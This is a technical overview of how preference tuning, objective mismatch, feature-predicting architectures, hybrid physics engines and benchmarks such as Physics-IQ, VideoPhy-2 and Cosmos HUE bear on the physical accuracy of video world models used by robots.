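*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's tuning method in full and compares it with DanceGRPO, which uses no KL penalty, and FlowGRPO, which uses the usual one. After 256 iterations, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO had both raised the reward, but voters preferred the untuned model's videos. When prompted for a kettle at a rolling boil, the DanceGRPO model produced a static, over-stylised clip. VideoAlign, the reward model, scored this clip 1.80 and the untuned model's version 1.18. In this comparison, human viewers were a better check on physics than the reward model trained to imitate them.

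According to Ye and colleagues, the usual KL penalty failed because it is calculated on videos generated by the model being trained. As those videos become less like the ones the frozen copy was trained on, the copy's estimates become unreliable. Their method's denoising loss avoids this problem because it uses real recordings.

In a shorter run using text prompts, DanceGRPO reached the highest average reward but lowered text alignment from 1.69 to 1.50, while the new method raised all three scores. Voters preferred the new method's videos to the untuned model's by 22.9 percentage points for text prompts and 4.2 with a starting image. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the margins were 8.4 points for text prompts and 12.5 with a starting image. The voters didn't know which model had made which video, but about half of the fifteen were among the paper's authors.

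One observation supports the view that appeal and physical accuracy improve together. When tuning had raised the denoising loss on recordings by more than 10%, most of the videos showed reward hacking. So large losses of predictive ability also make videos less appealing. Small losses may not, since whether a grasp succeeds can depend on a few pixels.

Their method doesn't remove the preference for certain outcomes. They prove that the ideal result of their objective is

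$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the recordings. This is the same reweighting as before, with recordings in place of the untuned model, so a taste for pick-ups would inflate their share just as much. In practice, Ye and colleagues simplify the reward term, so the released model needn't match this formula exactly. But an anchor to real video mainly protects against outputs that nobody likes, and a fake success is an output that people do like.

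Another remedy, giving text alignment more weight, could make that problem worse. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) reports steadier gains and less reward hacking when text alignment counts twice as much as each of VideoAlign's other two scores. In a robot's world model, this weighting would favor the criterion that rewards completed actions.

### Cosmos 3 and its separate robot policy

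For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA first trained a network to interpret images and video, then used its weights to initialise a generator. The generator learned from images, video and sound, and then from a mixture in which a quarter of the training concerned actions. The action data totalled 61,300 hours of hand, robot, vehicle and camera motion. The robot recordings included failed attempts so that the model would learn what happens when actions go wrong. Including these failures addresses one cause of success bias before any preference tuning begins.

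NVIDIA then made specialised versions. For image-to-video generation, it started from Super, a large model in the family, and used selected data instead of a reward model. The training set combined rebalanced clips from the original collection, 1,000 hand-picked videos and about 20,000 synthetic clips. NVIDIA used an automated search for the model's weak spots to choose further examples. Training lasted 10,000 iterations.

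On 28 May 2026 this version ranked first among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 22nd overall in public voting run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, was 1,246, and the open-weight runner-up's was 1,192. On the standard Elo scale, a model with that lead would win about 58% of votes between the two.

NVIDIA built the robot policy from Nano, a smaller model in the family, using a version that had not yet been specialised for viewers. It trained this version further on DROID, a collection of 76,000 recorded robot-arm attempts, after removing the failures. The policy takes in three camera views and predicts the next 32 joint positions, which cover about two seconds of movement. It also learned to predict video, but on the robot it skips the step that turns its prediction into pixels, so it produces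 no viewable video. When NVIDIA submitted the policy, it ranked first on three leaderboards: RoboLab, RoboArena and MolmoSpaces.

These results fit the claim that a model which learns the world better improves in both appeal and physical accuracy, because the same broad training led to a popular video generator and a strong robot policy. But they don't test how fine-tuning for viewers affects physical accuracy. The policy never went through that fine-tuning, and NVIDIA's scores on Physics-IQ, which compares generated video with filmed physical events, are for the general Super and Nano models, not the version that won the public vote.

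### Visual detail in Atari games

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) gave earlier evidence, in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, that visual detail can help an agent. They trained game-playing agents entirely inside DIAMOND, a world model that generates frames by removing noise. The benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, DIAMOND's agents averaged 1.46, which was then the best result for agents trained entirely inside a world model. Agents trained in IRIS, an older model that compresses each frame into discrete codes, averaged 1.05.

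Differences of a few pixels sometimes affected agents' scores. In *Asterix*, IRIS turned an enemy into a reward for one frame and back again in the next, which misleads an agent about what to chase. DIAMOND kept the two distinct, and agents trained in it scored about 3,700, compared with about 850 for those trained in IRIS. But DIAMOND did worse in *Demon Attack*, where its agents scored about 290 and IRIS's about 2,030.

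Sharpness and usefulness also went together in *Boxing*, where the opponent moves unpredictably. When DIAMOND generated a frame in a single step, it averaged the opponent's possible positions into a blur. With several steps, it drew the opponent sharply in one position. The sharp frame is better for both viewers and agents because the real game never shows a blurred opponent.

But "visual detail" in these experiments means fidelity to the true frame, and the training did not use human preferences. Alonso and colleagues also trained a version on 87 hours of recordings of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*. People could play inside it, and it stayed stable for hundreds of frames, but it let them jump again in mid-air because the recordings contained too few repeated jumps for the model to learn that the second one has no effect.

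Developers have since applied similar methods to robots, using much larger models. In November 2026 NVIDIA released four new Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation (Joshi, 2026, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*). Each has 16 billion parameters (O’Shei, 2026, *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*), compared with 4 million in DIAMOND's Atari model. One, Sim-Bimanual, predicts frames directly from a robot's 59 joint values. Another, Sim-Transfer, generates only the camera image and leaves contacts and depth to a conventional physics simulator.

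O'Shei considers the simulator-based approach far more reliable for testing policies. It also comes close to preventing tuning for appeal from changing the dynamics. If the simulator determines how objects move and the network follows it, tuning the network to match a preference for warm light can change only the lighting.

### What a correlation across models can show

Models that produce better-looking videos also tend to have better physics, which is a natural argument for tuning, but the pattern is uneven. Across the eleven models that NVIDIA compares on PAIBench-G in *Cosmos 3*, the correlation between quality score and domain score is about 0.5 with a starting image and roughly zero from text alone.

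A strong correlation wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose each model has a general ability $k$, which comes from its data and size, and a separate boost $s$ from tuning for appeal. Let its appeal be $A = k + s$ and its physics score $P = k - \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is the physics lost for each point of appeal that tuning adds. If ability and tuning vary independently across models, then

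$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,P) = \mathrm{Var}(k) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s).$$

Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 3, tuning has a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The correlation between appeal and physics is then $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$, even though tuning lowers every model's physics by one point for each point of appeal it adds. If tuning did no harm, the correlation would be 0.95. Both correlations are high because models differ more in ability than in tuning, so a high correlation doesn't show whether tuning is harmful.

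A comparison of one model before and after tuning avoids this problem, and Cosmos 3 includes one for still images. NVIDIA fine-tuned Super on selected pictures, partly to match human preferences. Its score from HPSv3, a reward model trained on human judgements of images, rose from 9.49 to 11.60, a large gain in predicted appeal. On 570 prompts about physical scenes, such as robots, fluids and construction sites, the share of checks it passed fell only slightly, from 89.64% to 89.54%. However, the checks measured whether each picture matched its prompt, and generating a still picture doesn't require predicting whether a grasp will hold.

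## The case for judging a world model only by its use to the agent

On the third view, a world model needs to be right only about things that would change the agent's decisions, so neither appeal nor physical accuracy in general is the right target. A robot choosing between two grasps needs to know which is more likely to hold, but not how the curtain behind the table will move.

Tao Dacheng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Daxiao Robotics, took this view at a Shanghai forum in July 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forum, Tao said developers had put too much computing power into making worlds look right and too little into making actions succeed. He said they were judging something meant for robots by a standard made for people.

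*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to bring its red tip to a target. A planner generates a video for each possible action and picks the action whose video ends with the tip closest to the target. One world model produces a sharp video of the tip arriving, but the action fails when the arm carries it out. Another model blurs the arm, yet the planner using it picks the best action available.

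They score decisions by regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one. Their test of whether to trust a decision ignores how the video looks. It uses estimates of the model's error and of how well the training data cover the actions in question. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, and those that failed 0.38. Video quality didn't separate good decisions from bad ones. (Closed-loop comparisons of video models, which come later, test this more widely.)

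Their measure of model error also leaves out any error that is the same for every action. For example, if a world model overrates every grasp by the same amount, the planner still chooses the right one.

### Objective mismatch

The idea comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the standard method solves two separate problems:

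$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i).$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states $s'$ as probable as possible. Control selects the actions that earn the most reward $r$ in the model's predictions. Because the training objective doesn't include reward, it penalizes prediction errors regardless of how much they affect the task. This problem is called objective mismatch.

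"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" tested whether models that predict more accurately also earn the agent more reward, using 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. It scored each model by likelihood, the probability the model assigns to recorded outcomes. On data from the whole range of possible situations, likelihood showed no clear relation to reward. Likelihood on recordings of expert control tracked reward better, which suggests that accuracy matters most in the situations a good controller meets.

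They then took one cart model and searched for small changes that would lower its reward without lowering its likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. So two models with almost the same prediction score can produce very different controllers.

These models predicted a few numbers, such as the cart's position. The mismatch can be far greater in a video model, because most of the pixels it learns to predict are irrelevant to any decision.

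### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what it means for a model to be accurate enough for its use. Let $v$ be a function that rates how good each state is for the agent. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator gives each state $s$ a new rating by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big].$$

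Here the policy picks the action $A$, the model supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $S'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Write $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for the same operator computed with a second model. Now choose the policies and the rating functions that matter for the agent's task, and call these two sets $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$. The models are value equivalent for that choice if

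$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

For example, suppose a robot can reach for a fruit in three ways, and its camera also shows the weather through a window. The only function in $\mathcal{V}$ rates a state 1 if the gripper holds the fruit and 0 if it doesn't, and there is no other reward. The Bellman operator then returns $\gamma$ times the probability that the robot picks up the fruit. The weather and the grasp are independent. The table compares two invented models. Prediction error is the KL divergence from reality, averaged over the three reaches.

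| | Reality | Model with the wrong weather | Model with the wrong grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 1 picks up the fruit | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Reach 2 picks up the fruit | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Reach 3 picks up the fruit | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sun in the window | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Prediction error (nats) | 0 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Reach the planner picks | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The model that gets the weather wrong is value equivalent to reality and ranks every reach correctly. The other model predicts nearly 20 times better overall, but using it lowers the robot's success rate by 20 percentage points. A developer who picked the model with the higher likelihood would pick the one that is worse for the robot.

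Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model is too limited to represent everything, the version with the best likelihood may not be value equivalent, even though another version within the same limits is. This can happen even with unlimited data. In three small test problems, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

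The harm from preference tuning therefore depends on what the model is used for. In the earlier example of two policies, tuning inflated both success rates but left the better policy ahead, unless people especially disliked the worse one's failures. A tuned model that ranks the policies correctly isn't value equivalent to reality, but it is good enough for choosing between them. It would badly mislead a developer who wanted to know how often the robot will fail in a customer's kitchen.

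### The next task

One objection is that a model fitted to one task may fail on the next. If the robot's next job is to close the blind when the sun shines, the model that gets the weather wrong becomes the worse of the two.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that only the true model is left once all policies and all functions are included. With finitely many states and actions, narrowing the set to the true model takes as many independent functions as there are states. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly describes objective mismatch as often acceptable when an agent has a single task, but critical to fix when the environment changes.

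Under the third view, the accuracy a world model needs depends on the robot's tasks. A robot that only packs boxes can use a model that is wrong about almost everything else. A household robot that must take on new chores needs a model that is right about most of what objects do, which is close to accurate physics in general, but even this robot doesn't need a model that people enjoy watching.

Researchers can avoid fitting a model to one task by training it without reward and supplying the goal later. They then need another way to determine which details the model should leave out.

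### Predicting features instead of pixels

AMI Labs, a company chaired by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, builds world models that predict abstract features and ignore unpredictable details. The design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each camera frame into features, which are arrays of numbers, and a predictor uses the current features and an action to predict the next features. The model does not generate frames, so people have no video to vote on.

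*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied this to real robot arms. The encoder first learned from a large collection of internet video by predicting the features of missing parts. The researchers then froze it and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot recordings, including failures. To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal and looks for the actions that minimise

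$$\big\| P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \big\|_1,$$

where $P$ is the predictor, $s$ the arm's position, $z$ the features of the current frame and $z_g$ those of the goal picture. The search samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples again near those, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again.

The researchers compared this planner with one that used an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model, which they fine-tuned on the same robot dataset. Each success rate comes from ten trials in one lab.

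| | Feature predictor | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

Each round of the feature predictor's search tried ten times as many candidates, so part of its advantage may come from searching more widely. It could do this because it checked each candidate about 150 times as fast. The two models also differed in size and training data, so the gap can't be attributed solely to predicting features rather than pixels. For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot received pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

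*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMI Labs and several universities, stacks feature predictors so that simulation needs no intermediate pictures. Each level uses its own features and predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the next level down. A simulated four-legged robot in a maze reached the goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, which also needed less computation for planning. A fourth level lowered success to 63%.

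The higher levels of the world model kept the robot's position in the maze and lost the pose of its legs, although nobody had specified which mattered. The legs swing too fast to predict far ahead, while position changes slowly. Planning a route requires position but not leg pose.

What is easy to predict isn't always what matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the DROID robot recordings, where the scene differs from episode to episode, the encoder kept the background, which barely changes within an episode, and discarded the robot. As a result, planning performance was zero. They fixed this by adding a loss that trains the model to infer the action taken between two successive sets of features. So far they have tested the DROID version only by comparing its planned arm movements with a human operator's, not by running a robot.

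In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tie the features to the robot's physical position and motion during training. This improved planning on all four of their tasks compared with the action-recovering loss alone. It seems that some physical information has to be added back to the features to make them useful.

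### Feature predictors have the mismatch too

Most feature predictors still train on prediction error, so objective mismatch affects them too. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a published model on a simulated block-pushing task and tested it after each pass through the data. The first pass cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the remaining error by 11% but raised success by only 0.2 points. Across the 15 versions from the first pass onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. Success also levelled off on harder cases, where it had started at 80%, so the plateau wasn't simply due to the task being too easy.

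*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces planning failures to how the planner measures its distance from the goal. The world model it examines records position almost perfectly, but the planner's distance measure stops distinguishing states beyond about 80 units and falls as the true distance grows beyond 120. Replacing only that measure raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%. The most successful replacement scored 0.82 for tracking physical distance, while the one that tracked it most closely scored 0.99 but reached 88% success.

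These results support the third view's central claim, because neither lower prediction error nor a closer match to physical distance reliably meant better decisions. They also make the view harder to apply, since the only sure way to learn whether a model is useful is to plan with it. Even a model that plans well in one setting may fail when the setting changes. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models, planning success for most models fell sharply after even mild changes to how the scene looked.

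### Can people inspect features?

A person can watch a generated video and notice fruit floating into a gripper, but can't see such an error by looking at an array of features. If a robot plans badly with a model that predicts only features, its developer can't replay the model's predictions as video.

Researchers have partial remedies. Zhang and colleagues trained separate decoders to turn features back into pictures, only so that people could view them. Cheung and He trained a decoder to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the features of real frames. They then froze it and applied it to predicted features, which gives the prediction error in physical units. This works only for quantities that someone chose to measure, and the decoder itself makes mistakes. In a task with a cube, almost all of the measured error was already present when the decoder read the features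 of real frames.

Watching a video is also a weaker check than it seems, as the example of the missed grasp shows.

### Letting a physics engine decide what happens

Another way to serve the agent is to separate physics from appearance. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts world models by what they output:

- Renderers produce pixels for people to look at, so visual quality matters most.
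- Simulators produce the state of the world, including the shape, position and motion of objects, in a form that programs can use.
- Planners produce actions.

By this definition, an action-conditioned video model is a renderer even when a robot uses it. World Labs argues that renderers can't be trusted to train robots, and that optimising for beauty can reduce the precision a robot needs. It offers no experimental evidence for either claim, and it sells tools for building simulated worlds. But the lack of accessible state is a real gap. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six whose models let a user look up the state of objects or physical parameters while the model is running.

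A hybrid system gets that state from a physics engine, which calculates motion and contact from physical laws, and the pictures from a generative model. 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Fysiverse, a system from Zhang Lihua's team that first calculates what will happen and then generates how it looks. The pictures matter because most robot policies choose actions from camera images, and a policy may behave differently if those images look unreal. The pictures therefore need to resemble the robot's own camera images, which may be grainy and badly lit, even if voters prefer more beautiful ones.

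The split protects the physics only if the generator's images match the engine's state. If the engine leaves the fruit on the table and the generator shows it in the gripper, the policy receives images of a successful grasp. But unlike in a pure video model, a program can catch this error, because the engine records where the fruit is.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a related system that combines generated environments with robot simulation. The system records a real task, rebuilds it as an interactive simulation, and checks the copy by running the same actions in both. It then varies the lighting, clutter, object positions and physical properties, and trains a policy on the variations. The company says policies trained this way, with no real-world training data, ran for an hour without human help on five tasks, including plugging in cables and moving test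 tubes.

World Labs also states the third view almost exactly. It says a simulation must "support the same decisions as reality" but needn't match real success rates. It tested this on a task in which one robot arm hands a cube to another, running each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the robot. The versions ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real trials.

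Developers are now automating much of the work of building scenes for physics engines. The traditional objection to these engines is that someone has to build every scene by hand, measuring shapes, weights and friction. With NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, which generates scenes automatically, one policy succeeded in 100% of simulated trials and 96% of real ones. But World Labs warns that automatically generated objects can look correct while having the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, causing nonsensical physics.

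Fluids and cloth are harder to simulate. According to World Labs, simulating them together with rigid objects takes orders of magnitude more computation than simulating one kind of material. Its cable tasks show that engineers can simulate some flexible objects by choosing a suitable model for each task. But none of its published examples involves pouring a liquid or folding a shirt, and a video model trained on recordings may still be more practical for chores like those.

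## How physical accuracy is measured and who can judge it

Whether tuning a world model for appeal improves or harms its physical accuracy depends partly on which physical errors people can notice. A reward model trained on viewers' votes may learn some physics if viewers notice most of these errors, but collecting more votes won't help if they miss the ones that matter for a robot.

Researchers test the physics of generated video in two ways. Reference-based tests measure predictive accuracy by comparing the video with a recording of a real event with the same starting point. Judge-based tests measure physical plausibility by having people or a vision-language model (a VLM judge) rate whether the video looks right.

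### Physics-IQ

The best-known reference-based test is Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025). It covers 66 filmed events from solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. Three fixed cameras recorded each event twice, giving 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a description that doesn't give away the outcome, and generates the next five seconds.

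A program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame in the real and the generated video. If $R$ and $G$ are the two sets of moving pixels, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|}.$$

Physics-IQ combines four measures:

- Spatial overlap ($S$) checks whether things move in the right places, at any time.
- Spatiotemporal overlap ($T$) compares the moving pixels frame by frame, so the timing has to be right too.
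- Weighted spatial overlap ($W$) also counts how much motion each place sees, which separates a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once.
- Mean squared error ($E$) compares the pixels' colours directly.

Real events never repeat exactly. The two takes of the same event overlap by only 68%, 54% and 58% on the first three measures. Physics-IQ therefore divides a model's overlaps by those of the second take, written with a zero below, so that a real repeat scores 100:

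$$\text{score} = 100\left[\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S}{S_0}+\frac{T}{T_0}+\frac{W}{W_0}\right) - (E - E_0)\right].$$

For example, in *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), the open video model Wan2.2 predicted where things would move much better than when they would move. It reached 54.9% of the real repeat's overlap for place, 17.1% for place and time together, and 35.7% for place and amount. The average is 35.9, and subtracting 0.5 for extra pixel error gives a score of 35.4.

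### Realism and physics in 2025

In early 2025, how realistic a model's videos looked seemed unrelated to how physically accurate they were. Motamed and colleagues tested eight versions of six video models. To measure realism, they showed the VLM Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asked which was generated. Gemini correctly identified the videos from OpenAI's Sora only 55.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any model and close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10.0. VideoPoet had the highest physics score, 29.5, but Gemini identified its videos 77.3% of the time. In one failure, Runway Gen 3 had to continue a video of a burning match going into water. A candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire from the match, although each frame looked fine on its own.

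Across the eight versions, the correlation between realism and physical accuracy was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.4. The realism judge's scores are also doubtful, since its explanations often had nothing to do with the video. Sora often cut to a new shot, which invalidates a pixel comparison regardless of the physics. The experiment therefore showed that a model can produce realistic pictures with poor physics, but not that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated in general.

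### Current scores

Scores have roughly doubled since then. The table gives the unassisted results that *Cosmos 3* listed in June 2026, with VideoPoet's 2025 scores for comparison. (Generating several videos and choosing one with a physics reward raises the scores further, as the section on physics rewards explains.)

| Model | From one image | From a three-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 43.8 | 59.7 |
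| Sora 2 | 42.3 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Wan2.2 | 38.3 | – |
| Magi-1 | – | 56.0 |
| VideoPoet (2025) | 20.3 | 29.5 |

Models do better with a clip, which shows how fast things are already moving.

These numbers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. NVIDIA used another model to refine its prompts repeatedly. When Rädsch and colleagues ran Cosmos 3 Nano on the benchmark's original prompts, it scored 21.7 from one image, about half of NVIDIA's figure. Their own improved prompts raised that to 27.8. Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original prompts in October 2025 but only 12.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop with repeated runs but don't explain it. Better prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised the score to 25.3.

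An audit of the Physics-IQ benchmark found that 69 of its 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt omitted the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck, so the collision couldn't be predicted even with perfect knowledge of physics. The corrected version, Physics-IQ Verified, removes the stray movement, scores each scene separately and caps each measure at the level reached by a repeat filming of the real experiment. Of six models tested, Wan2.2 ranked first under the original version but third under the corrected one, and the rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.46.

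On the corrected benchmark, Grok Imagine Video scored highest of those six models, at 34.8. By 16 September 2026, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) ranked first of 17 models, scoring 45.5 from one image. That score can't be compared with Cosmos 3's 43.8, which uses the old scale. Prompts mattered here too, since captions that focus on physics raised the scores of two other models.

The rise in scores since 2025 is probably too large to come from prompts alone. But a lead of one or two points, such as Cosmos 3's over Sora 2, is weak evidence that the leading model has better physics.

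### One recording of an uncertain event

A reference-based test penalises a model for showing an outcome that could have happened but didn't. Rädsch and colleagues list this among Physics-IQ's limitations.

The penalty also favours models that understate uncertainty. Let $Y$ be some quantity in the real event, such as where a ball stops, and let $X$ be the same quantity in a generated video. If the two are independent given the starting scene, the expected squared error is

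$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = (\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are their averages. A model that reproduces the real distribution exactly has an expected error of $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. A model that stops the ball at the average position every time has half that error, although it is wrong about how much the outcome varies.

Suppose a policy picks up a piece of fruit in 60% of real attempts. A world model that shows a successful pick-up in 60% of its videos agrees with a randomly chosen real recording $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always shows success agrees 60% of the time. A test with one recording per scene would therefore give a higher score to the model that never shows a failure, so tuning that makes a world model show too many successes could raise its score.

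*What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) investigates why video models can score higher on physics benchmarks when they take fewer denoising steps. Its experiments on five open models test whether the higher scores mean that the distribution of generated videos is closer to that of real videos, or only that the scoring favours a different amount of variation among the generated videos.

This problem is smaller when the start of the video nearly determines what follows. Physics-IQ's scenes are meant to be predictable in this way, and giving a world model the exact gripper commands also helps. The problem remains serious when small differences could change the outcome, and a fair test then requires repeated trials and a comparison of how often each outcome occurs.

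### What judges reward

Judge-based tests accept any outcome that looks possible, which avoids penalising valid alternatives. But they can also reward a model for showing very little, because a still video has no motion that could break physical laws. VideoPhy-2 tests actions in which people interact with objects. Its automatic judge rates each video from 1 to 5 for how well it matches the prompt and for physical common sense. In *MOALIGN*, Bhowmik, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2025) gave this judge videos that repeated the first frame of CogVideoX videos. The frozen videos scored 91.0 for physical common sense, while the moving originals scored 64.5.

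VideoPhy-2's main score guards against this by counting only videos rated at least 4 on both scales. The frozen videos scored 15.1 on this measure, and the originals scored 22.3. Physics-IQ has a different safeguard, because a still video has no overlap with a scene in which something moves. Partial stillness is harder to detect. Bhowmik and colleagues' own training method raised the score for physical common sense to 75.0, but they note that it sometimes reduced motion as well.

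Results on a judge-based test also depend on which judge is used. *SPAR* (2026) uses 180 difficult VideoPhy-2 prompts and has GPT-6 Sol, instead of the benchmark's own judge, rate the videos, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

Two other benchmarks are closer to robotics. PAIBench-G, the video-generation part of PAI-Bench, has 1,044 prompts with images, covering people, driving, common sense, robotics (107 prompts), physics and industry. Its overall score is the average of the quality and domain scores described earlier. NVIDIA's PBench has the same two kinds of score. For its domain questions, VLMs write candidates about space, time and basic physics, and people remove the bad ones and correct mistakes.

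Of RBench's 650 cases, 250 cover different types of task, such as long sequences of actions, and 400 cover different types of robot, from single arms to humanoids. Half of the score is for completing the task plausibly, and half is for keeping the robot and objects stable and the motion smooth.

*Cosmos 3* reports that scores on both benchmarks correlate strongly with human rankings of models, with a correlation of 0.92 for PAIBench-G and a rank correlation of 0.96 across 25 models for RBench. But both scores combine appeal with physical accuracy, so these correlations don't show that the judges can detect physical errors. The choice of judge also matters on PAIBench-G. NVIDIA couldn't reproduce the public leaderboard's results, which used a newer VLM, and chose an older one for its own comparisons.

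### Narrow questions for people

In Cosmos HUE, the NVIDIA human evaluation mentioned earlier, people answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving general impressions. A VLM pipeline writes the questions for each of 100 PAIBench-G prompts, and reviewers add questions about failures it misses. "Yes" is always the good answer, and "unclear" counts as "no". Each model generates five videos per prompt, and its score is the share of "yes" answers.

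NVIDIA argues that people rating a video from 1 to 5 have to notice several things, weigh them against each other and turn the result into a number, and that each step adds noise. This is plausible, but *Cosmos 3* compares the human answers with an automatic score, not with 1-to-5 ratings of the same videos.

The ten text-to-video models span about 10 points on these human scores, compared with about 4 on PAIBench-G. Unlike the totals, the breakdown by question type shows what the raters noticed. Each range in the table runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

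| Type of question | Made from text | Made with a starting image | Real video (text, image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt or scene | 86.9–94.3 | 83.4–90.3 | 95.0, 94.8 |
| Physical laws | 73.8–88.4 | 74.6–87.7 | 90.5, 93.2 |
| Geometry | 73.6–91.0 | 75.7–89.2 | 94.1, 95.1 |
| Visual integrity | 89.9–93.9 | 89.5–94.2 | 94.8, 95.4 |

The models differ most in physics and geometry and least in visual integrity. This is good evidence that people can tell models apart by their physics when asked about it. By contrast, some of PAIBench-G's quality scores barely differ between current models. In NVIDIA's tests of its own design choices, every reported smoothness score was 99.4 or 99.5.

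The human answers also fit the view that visual appeal and physical accuracy go together, and fit it better than the 2025 result did. Across the ten models, scores for visual integrity and physical laws have a correlation of about 0.85, with or without a starting image. But the same people judged both, so they may have scored physics more leniently when a video looked good. A correlation across models also doesn't show how tuning changes any one of them.

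The last column shows how reliable the answers are. Real videos obey physics, yet on the text prompts they passed only 90.5% of the questions about physical laws. NVIDIA attributes the failures to prompts that didn't quite fit the videos and questions that were too strict or ambiguous. Real videos beat the best generator on these questions by only about two points, so Cosmos HUE may soon be unable to distinguish the best models' videos from real ones. NVIDIA puts the margin of error for top scores at about 0.6 points, but the true margin is wider because this estimate treats answers about the same video as independent.

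A video can also pass most of its questions and still contain a failure that would ruin a robot's attempt. If each of 20 independent checks has a 90% chance of passing, a video passes all of them only 12% of the time. Human World Bench, another NVIDIA test, is closer to the stricter standard of passing every check. People watch 180 generated videos of hands doing tasks and judge whether each video as a whole follows the instruction and whether it is physically plausible. The small version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 82.6 on Cosmos HUE with a starting image but only 32.8 on this test. The tests use different scenes, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the gap.

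### How well judges detect errors in robot videos

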